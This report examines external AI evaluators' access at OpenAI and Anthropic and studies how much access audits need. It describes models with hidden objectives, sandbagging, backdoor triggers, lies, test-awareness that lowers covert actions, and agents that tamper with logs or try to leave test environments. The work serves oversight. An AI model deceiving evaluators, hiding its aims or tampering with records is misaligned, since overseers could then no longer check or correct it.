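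Confirming that claim is much harder, and OpenAI's limits on access make it harder still. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. If a model attempted subversion in March and the agreed period began in April, Apollo could search diligently and find nothing. It could then conclude only that it found no attempt in the period it examined.

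OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will struggle to assess a claim of technical difficulty. OpenAI cited lack of time during the Hugging Face investigation. The difficulty may have been real, but OpenAI supplied the fuller records within two weeks.

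Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

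Apollo could publish the conclusion that "training did give the model an incentive to subvert" while the training records that support it stay private. This is much better than deleting the conclusion, but readers, including other researchers, would have to trust Apollo's reasoning without being able to check it, and OpenAI could publicly dispute the finding while holding the only evidence.

### The attestation rule

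The most unusual term is the rule that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only with OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down an experiment. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and, if it found one, report the gap on that evidence. If the logs were outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. OpenAI could decline. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

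There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes describe a plan that nobody carried out. A formal statement also puts the company on record, so a false one would embarrass it, and possibly do it more serious harm, if it came to light. An evaluator choosing between one engineer's recollection and an official confirmation would usually prefer the confirmation.

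But the rule is weakest where conversations matter most, because evaluators talk to staff largely to find out what the records omit, and that is hard to establish independently. OpenAI also controls access to its staff. Apollo's researchers may speak to employees OpenAI has approved, and must send any follow-up about confidential information through the company. If an employee who is not on the list approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An engineer with something awkward to tell Apollo would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

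The right to report a refusal keeps the rule from being a simple veto. For example, Apollo could write that it asked for six attestations and OpenAI declined five, and readers would judge what that implies. This check works only if Apollo asks often and reports every refusal, which an evaluator hoping for a second contract may be reluctant to do.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the run's checkpoints, its monitoring records, and records of what the model did during training and testing.

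Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. It has more freedom than it did in August, when it had to work through seven agreed questions, but the scope is much narrower than it wanted. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. In November, OpenAI and METR had reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, and had not settled its scope.

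METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it assess the company's risks, incidents and practices, while its agreement with OpenAI covers only one training run for now. METR has the same standards and ambitions at both companies, so the difference must come mostly from what each developer was willing to grant.

Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It gets access to selected models, including unreleased ones, the tests and their results, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It is not allowed to share results about internal-only models with the public. OpenAI uses its most capable models internally before releasing them, and never releases some, so the public might not hear about the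 models for which an outside opinion would be most useful.

OpenAI and Transluce also intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect the decision to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps fix a training run is in a poor position to judge it afterwards. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

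Infobae reports that Apollo and Goodfire are paid for their work, while METR and Transluce are unpaid but may accept free computing or model usage.

### Employee-level access, or a first phase

Many safety researchers thought the November terms fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions partly support this, since they list researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. An ordinary employee would find it hard to do her job without reading the company's messages or speaking freely to colleagues.

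Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and was one of three safety researchers the company later dismissed. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing, and contrasted real employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job". An evaluator hired for a specific job gets the records for that job and answers the question, but one with an employee's access can also notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about, such as agents exchanging messages on a board that shouldn't exist.

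Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that from inside OpenAI he had watched outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were bargaining at all when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access, and he said nobody had a good answer.

thezvi adds a complaint about purpose. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although this came first in Amodei's description of the evaluator's job. The planned Transluce follow-up would come closest, because it would look at how the company uses test results.

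OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, accepts that the collaborations are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a step towards broader ones.

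The critics have the stronger argument about September. Altman promised employee-like access and OpenAI has not given it. The lack of a standard is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had none either and had announced much broader terms a month earlier. Whether this is a first phase will become clearer in 2027. The follow-up with Transluce and the second METR assessment are only intentions, and OpenAI could drop either without breaking any contract that anyone has described.

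### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, had already set out what evaluators wanted in an open letter on 18 September, six days after the pledges. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists five conditions and had more than 200 signatories by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for third-party evaluations in general, as an example of how to write such conditions into formal terms.

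The table splits the letter's five conditions into their main parts and adds AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest.

| Minimum condition | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** evaluators keep full editorial control | METR publishes without prior approval | Apollo keeps its conclusions, but OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
| **Independence:** no ownership by a developer, other significant business with it, or pay that depends on findings | METR takes no pay for risk assessments | Apollo and Goodfire receive pay; METR and Transluce do not |
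| **Conflicts of interest (AEF-1):** a check on evaluators' employment, and disclosure of ownership by a competitor | UA.News mentions no such rule | Infobae mentions no such rule |
| **Range of views:** several evaluators across the main areas of risk | Others take part, but only METR has top-tier access | Four organisations, mostly working on alignment and safeguards |
| **Openness:** evaluators can publish methods, findings and terms of access | METR can describe the cuts and dispute them | Apollo can explain its terms and the effect of cuts; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
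| **Redaction:** only for intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety, and within a time limit | Customer data, privileged material, certain architecture details; UA.News mentions no time limit | Confidential information; Infobae mentions no time limit |
| **Board:** prompt and unfiltered communication | UA.News mentions no such right | A board safety committee sees full reports and can talk to evaluators directly |
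| **Retaliation:** protection from lawsuits and from loss of funding | UA.News mentions none, though METR has its own donors | Infobae mentions none |
| **Systems:** the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Broadly comparable to risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and questions |
| **Staff:** candid one-on-one conversations | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo speaks to approved staff, under the attestation rule |

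Anthropic's agreement is much closer to the letter but differs in places. The letter doesn't list legal privilege as a ground for redaction. It would let a developer redact anything that touches a critical interest in intellectual property, while the reports of Anthropic's terms mention only certain details of architecture. OpenAI's terms are more explicit about the board. Its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, can read the full reports and speak to the evaluators directly.

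Evaluators also seem willing to work when the conditions aren't met. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He and Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted six weeks of selected access and a bar on publishing some of its results. This is understandable, since the alternative was probably no access at all. But a developer that reads the letter now knows that good evaluators will accept weaker conditions.

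The letter lists METR's Frontier Risk Report and work by Transluce and SecureBio as early examples of AEF-1's adoption. METR offered companies a silent exit in that exercise, so either AEF-1 permits silent exits or METR followed the standard only in part.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the standard's independence rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that it is owned by a competitor of the company under evaluation, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the developer and offers him a job there halfway through the evaluation, at four times his salary.

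A longer form and a waiting period between jobs could probably fix most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, and he doubts that AEF-1 can do it. Evaluators who hope to come back have a reason to be lenient. METR's own disclosures about its working relationships support his point.

Bak-Coleman also questions how separate the evaluators are from one another. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), notes that a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and that many of the forum's members are funded by the same circle of donors. One shared adviser proves very little, but the letter asks developers to bring in evaluators with differing viewpoints, and four organisations with overlapping staff and funders may offer fewer than four distinct viewpoints.

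### Other developers

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord, and the forum's letter cites public statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the calls for embedding evaluators. Signing the Accord or publicly supporting embedding does not settle who will be embedded, what they can access or what they can publish.

Some of these companies could build on earlier work with METR, which has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has received access and free model usage from xAI. They could also copy Anthropic's terms with METR, which are more generous than any an evaluator had obtained from a developer a year earlier.

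## How much access to a model does a reliable finding need?

The agreements of late 2026 let some evaluators open nearly everything a developer's risk staff can, while others see only selected models and test results. How much this difference matters depends on the finding. An evaluator can learn how a model answers ordinary questions by asking it many of them, but she usually needs more than its answers to learn whether the model or its developer is hiding something. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure how much more access is needed, though they don't settle the question for the most capable models.

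### The case against testing from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that testing inputs and outputs alone cannot support strong claims about safety. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, restates the core of the argument. A model accepts too many possible inputs to sample efficiently, so a result depends heavily on which prompts and techniques the evaluator tries. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour).

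Suppose a model behaves well unless a message contains one particular 12-digit number. There are a trillion such numbers, so an evaluator who sends a million messages, each with a different number, has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. If she misses it, she can truthfully report that a million tests found nothing wrong.

The objection applies much more to reassuring findings than to alarming ones. An evaluator without access to a model's internals can show that it is able to write working attack software by getting it to do so once, but a thousand failed attempts would not show that it is unable to. Developers mostly want evaluators to confirm reassuring claims, such as OpenAI's claim that red teaming does not bring out subversion, and black-box testing supports such claims least well.

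Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box access, which they consider the minimum for an informative audit. It works regardless of the model's internal design, lets the auditor test situations that haven't come up yet, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They also argue that its results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. That last argument is weaker now, because recent models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Cen and Alur left open the question of when an audit needs stronger access, which experiments can investigate.

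### Auditing games

An auditing game tests the auditors. One team builds a model with a flaw, and other teams, who don't know what the flaw is, try to find it.

In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the builders gave a language model a hidden objective. Developers often train a model with a second model that scores its answers, and the hidden objective was to exploit known biases in such scorers. If a scorer gave higher marks to answers that contained a list, for instance, a model with this objective would add lists whether or not they helped the user. The builders also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

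*AuditBench* (2026), a later paper on auditing tools, reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Between them, the teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internals and analyse its training data, but not every team could do all three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to having samples of the training data, and notes that the one team without them failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the other team had access only through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model.

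This result is decent evidence that outsiders miss things, but weaker evidence that evaluators need white-box access. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, and there was only one such team. If the winning teams succeeded mainly because they had the training data, an evaluator with a full copy of the weights and no data might also have failed. The game may also overstate how useful training data is, because the builders deliberately trained the flaw into the model. An unintended flaw might leave less evidence in the data.

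*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. *AuditBench* reports that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. A low score from a model that is holding back can look just like a low score from a weak model, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the model's internal activity or its performance after further training.

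Games with human teams are hard to repeat because they need skilled auditors with time to spare, and auditors who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* therefore offers a collection of models with different hidden behaviours, on which researchers can compare auditing tools. It trains the models to resist questioning to varying degrees, because a model that reveals its hidden behaviour as soon as someone asks is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims.

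Another solution is to let an AI model do the auditing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), one language model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and another, the auditor, has to guess the word. In one version the auditor gets only a prompt and the reply, while in another it also gets words that a tool has extracted from the first model. The researchers kept everything else as equal as they could, so they could attribute any difference in performance to the extra information. Marks's game could not isolate the effect of one kind of access like this.

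### Varying access, data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho took this approach much further in November 2026. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever information an evaluator has about a model and estimates, for example, how likely a reply is to be a lie. Because the auditor is a program, they could change its resources one at a time and measure the effect.

They varied three resources:

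- **Model access** starts with the output alone. The next step adds the numerical scores behind the output, which for a language model are log-probabilities, a measure of how likely the model considered each word. Further steps add the activations of hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, beginning with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data** is the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with the model. It does not mean the model's training data, which mattered so much in Marks's game.
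- **Compute** is the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a question about the model and a measure of how well the probe answers it.
2. Fix one combination of access, data and compute.
3. Train the probe with only those resources, on examples where the right answer is known.
4. Score the probe on examples it has not met.
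5. Repeat this for every combination, and try different probe designs so that a poor design doesn't make the resources look inadequate.
6. Draw lines joining the combinations that score equally well.

These lines are level curves, like the contour lines on a map. If one line connects a point with a lot of data and little access to a point with little data and a lot of access, the evaluator can trade one for the other. If extra access never moves the probe onto a better line, the access adds nothing for that question.

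#### Fairness

The first question was how differently a model treats two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer only yes or no, and asked the probe to estimate each one's fairness gap. In symbols, the gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, A marks the person's group, and E is an average. If a model approves loans for 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

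Model access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. An error of 0.10 would be serious in the loan example, because the evaluator might report a gap of 0.05 or 0.25 instead of 0.15.

This result makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs. An outsider who can send enough queries can get the relevant evidence, so an embedded evaluator would have little advantage.

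#### Manipulation

The second question was whether the developer had cheated by returning the model's answer to a different loan application from the one the evaluator submitted. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. To make the cheating hard to spot, they chose, as far as possible, a similar application that the model had decided the other way with about the same confidence.

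The probe was evaluated by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. More data could not replace access here, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which application produced it. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, though that includes probes that learned from only one query per model. When the probe had some access beyond the answers, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

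In an easier version of the test, the researchers didn't match the model's confidence. The substituted applications then tended to be borderline cases, and the raw score alone was enough to catch nearly all the cheating. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends on how carefully the developer might cheat, and a contract that gives her just enough access to detect clumsy manipulation may not let her detect a skilled attempt.

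#### Lies

The third question was whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues used four existing models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, along with recorded exchanges from a public dataset. In a typical exchange, a user asks whether Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

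Access to the model's hidden layers mattered most, and one layer gave most of the benefit. Access to the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 exchanges to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, and about 0.06 when it did. With 3,000 exchanges, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

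The averages hide a large difference between models. The table gives the scores of the largest probes on two of them.

| Access and data | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text, 3,000 exchanges | 0.798 | 0.855 |
| Text and log-probabilities, 3,000 exchanges | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| One hidden layer as well, 100 exchanges | 0.849 | 0.983 |
| One hidden layer as well, 3,000 exchanges | 0.961 | 0.996 |

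If a developer withholds all hidden layers but offers log-probabilities and unlimited exchanges, an evaluator testing Mistral should probably accept. With log-probabilities, she scores 0.856 from 1,000 exchanges and 0.883 from 3,000, compared with 0.849 from one hidden layer and 100 exchanges. On this model, about ten exchanges with log-probabilities are therefore as useful as one with a hidden layer.

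The same offer is a bad one on Qwen. The evaluator scores 0.884 with 3,000 exchanges, but she would score 0.983 with only 100 exchanges and access to a hidden layer. The last 1,200 of the 3,000 exchanges raise her score by just 0.018. However, they mostly repeated statements already in the data, so a more varied set might have helped more.

On Mistral, more exchanges can make up for the lack of hidden-layer access only if the evaluator also has the log-probabilities. With the reply text alone, even 3,000 exchanges give only 0.798, less than the hidden layer achieves with 100. Strictly black-box access therefore performed worse than hidden-layer access on both models. An evaluator couldn't know in advance whether a new model would behave like Mistral or like Qwen, so it is risky for a standard to set a fixed rate at which exchanges can replace hidden-layer access.

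### What the probes leave unproven

Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they had learned from and 0.67 on the others. In one of the new kinds, a user states a harmful aim and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on these lies.

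More access sometimes lowered scores. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama probe averaged 0.570 with log-probabilities and 0.492 with access to every layer. More data also lowered the average score on new kinds of lie whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. This may be because the probe learns the peculiarities of its training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, and richer information contains more of them.

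This matters a lot for frontier models because nobody has a labelled collection of the lies an evaluator most wants to catch. She can train a probe on a model told to lie about cities, but she can't be sure it would detect a model concealing its aims without being told to. A score of 0.99 on cities might give her false confidence.

The fairness and manipulation results are even further from current AI, because the classifiers in those experiments take five numbers as input and have fewer than a thousand parameters. The exact figures probably don't carry over, but the reasons behind the results probably do: averages need many samples, and a bare answer is easy to fake.

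The scores are also lower bounds, because a trained probe shows what one method can do with certain resources, and a better method might do more with the same ones. The probes worked from fixed sets of queries, while a human evaluator can follow up an odd reply. The experiments did not include training data, fine-tuning (further training of the model by the evaluator) or internal records. Goyal and colleagues mention separate work in which white-box probes for deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones, so the large gains on Qwen may not be typical.

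The study supports a division of labour. Many outsiders with limited access could check for unfair treatment, while the few embedded evaluators could investigate concealment.

### When a model can tell that it is under test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing research group AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. If a model is also capable of deception, it might behave well during evaluation and differently after release.

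There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they think they may be under test. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be under test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send requests and read replies couldn't have run this experiment, and might have reported a rate well below the one to expect in real use.

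Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because a model may detect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined the internal activations of its model Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. An evaluator who could read all the written reasoning but not the activations would have missed most of these signs.

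Apollo Research makes three recommendations:

1. Evaluators should get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations.
2. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
3. Outsiders should get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

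The third is the most useful because it will keep up as techniques change. It is also close to what Anthropic later gave METR. A developer can hardly call a method too experimental for outsiders if its own safety claims rely on it.

The argument is strong, with two reservations. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations, some of them for pay, so it has an interest in the conclusion. And the o3 experiment required being able to edit a model's reasoning, which a developer could allow without giving access to the model's activations. The case for access to activations depends more on the Mythos Preview figures, which came from Anthropic's own tools. A detector of unspoken awareness could have the same weakness as the lie detectors and work less well in situations unlike those used to build it, so an evaluator with access to activations could still miss concealment.

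### The EU Code and the three Access Levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out commitments for developers that sign it, including duties to report to regulators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't list what an evaluator gets in each case.

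The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Outside evaluators had a week or less before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators under the Code includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations and other internals. This supports the argument for giving outside evaluators the same access, but doesn't by itself entitle them to it.

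Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to make "appropriate" more concrete. Each level combines model access, time and information about the model, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Queries to several versions, including some without safety training; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Activations and other internals, fuller control of fine-tuning, direct access to filters |
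| **Information** | Outline of training data, basic instructions given to the model, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | Detailed contents of training data, full internal test reports |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Standard in the Code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
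| **When it might suit** | Minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | Large jump in abilities | Large jump in abilities where the decision to release depends on the result |

The match with the Code is the paper's own interpretation. The paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that using best practice does not necessarily satisfy it. It describes Level 2 as clearly feasible for developers, since the remaining security risks seem manageable. Level 3 counts as experimental because, according to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) as of January 2026.

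Papers define "black-box access" differently. Charnock and colleagues count switching off a filter as black-box access and log-probabilities as grey-box, while Goyal and colleagues count log-probabilities as black-box. The difference matters because log-probabilities were decisive in the Mistral example. An evaluator who reports "black-box access" should therefore list what she had access to.

The two papers also seem to disagree about trade-offs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can sometimes swap one resource for another, while Charnock and colleagues write that different kinds of access don't appear to substitute for one another. They give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find with queries alone even if the evaluator has the whole training set. But Charnock and colleagues also allow that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because log-probabilities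 give more precise results from fewer samples. Both papers are compatible with the view that more queries can sharpen an estimate when the outputs contain the relevant information but can't supply information that the outputs lack.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusion an auditor wants to reach. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident readers can be in an audit and what the auditor needs to justify that confidence. The levels apply to a company as well as its models, so from the second level up they also call for extensive access to documents and staff.

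| Level | Time and model access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; grey-box access and samples of training logs | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
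| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; white-box access to all models | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident records and checks on hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

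At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to catch fraud. The biggest change comes at AAL-3, where an auditor should catch most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is for readers, such as a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty, who assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both would need large, prompt investment. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

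The levels help interpret the agreements of late 2026. The Hugging Face investigation lasted six days, shorter than expected even at AAL-1, although the evaluators had kinds of internal records that aren't required at that level. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI look more like AAL-2, at least in length and in the kinds of records offered. METR's standing access to Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-3, but METR has a small team there and no published right to examine any system it chooses.

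AAL-2 also relies on the assumptions that the areas the auditor samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her. The first assumption failed in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was far from representative, apparently without any intent to mislead. Deeper access to the model would not have revealed this.

Both sets of levels are based on existing practice, comparisons with other fields and expert judgement rather than measurements, and both appeared ten months before the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. Nobody has yet measured, for example, what share of the faults missed in a three-week black-box test evaluators would catch with several months of grey-box access. Auditing games could provide such figures if researchers planted faults in large models and gave different teams the access that each level specifies.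 Until then, the levels are more useful for identifying claims that are too strong for an evaluator's access than for certifying that her access was sufficient.

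## Which records, systems and people should an evaluator be able to reach?

Deeper access to a model can help an evaluator find out what the model can do and whether it is hiding something, but it helps much less with checking whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

Suppose a developer requires staff to stop a training run if an agent tries to leave its test environment, and requires the head of safety to approve any restart in writing. A monitor flags an attempt, and an engineer stops the run but then restarts it without asking anyone. The finished model could have exactly the same weights as one produced by an approved restart, so no test of the model could reveal that the engineer broke the rule.

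The evidence is in the developer's records and in its employees' memories.

| Evidence | What it could show about the Friday restart | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Training records** | The run stopped at 18:10 and resumed at 18:25 | Who decided to resume, and why |
| **Incident logs** | How staff classified the alarm | Alarms that nobody logged |
| **Transcripts** | What the agent did and how it reasoned | What staff did about it |
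| **Internal messages** | The engineer told a colleague she couldn't wait until Monday | Anything people said aloud |
| **Risk decisions** | The file contains no written approval | Whether somebody approved the restart by phone |
| **Staff interviews** | Whether engineers often restart runs this way | Whatever people forget or prefer not to mention |

Developers already base claims about risk on evidence of this kind. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public material for its section on automated research, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic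 had framed them, problems that nobody could have found by testing the model. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR (2026) told its supporters in June that because it had deep access for its Frontier Risk Report, it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. This is METR's view of its own work, but it fits the pattern.

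Records are useful only if they are accurate, and AI agents can tamper with them, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, according to its *Updates*. An evaluator therefore needs to see both the logs and how the developer produces and protects them.

### What METR asked for after the Hugging Face attack

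On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents defy human intentions. It wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and what in their training or use caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thought investigators would need.

Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. This helps them find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what its motive was, which a record of one bad action rarely settles. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. For example, an agent that deletes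 a log file might be hiding something, or it might be clearing a full disk. If investigators run the agent again with plenty of disk space and it still deletes the file, the full-disk explanation becomes much less likely.

An evaluator should be able to reach **complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events**. With these, the evaluator can determine which models took part and under what conditions, how their reasoning changed during the incident, and whether agents worked together or tried to deceive people. The gaps in OpenAI's first selection showed why the transcripts need to be complete.

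An evaluator should be able to interview employees, who can explain which safeguards were running and what the developer had expected the agents to do. Without knowing those expectations, the evaluator can't tell whether the agents' behaviour was a surprise.

**Classifiers over the training data.** Here a classifier is an AI model with written instructions to sort records, for example by whether an agent tried to get round a restriction. Investigators could run one over the training data to count how often similar incidents happened during training and check whether they suddenly became common. If training rewarded many of them, it may have taught the model to misbehave. This access is fairly discreet, because investigators could take away the counts without copying the data.

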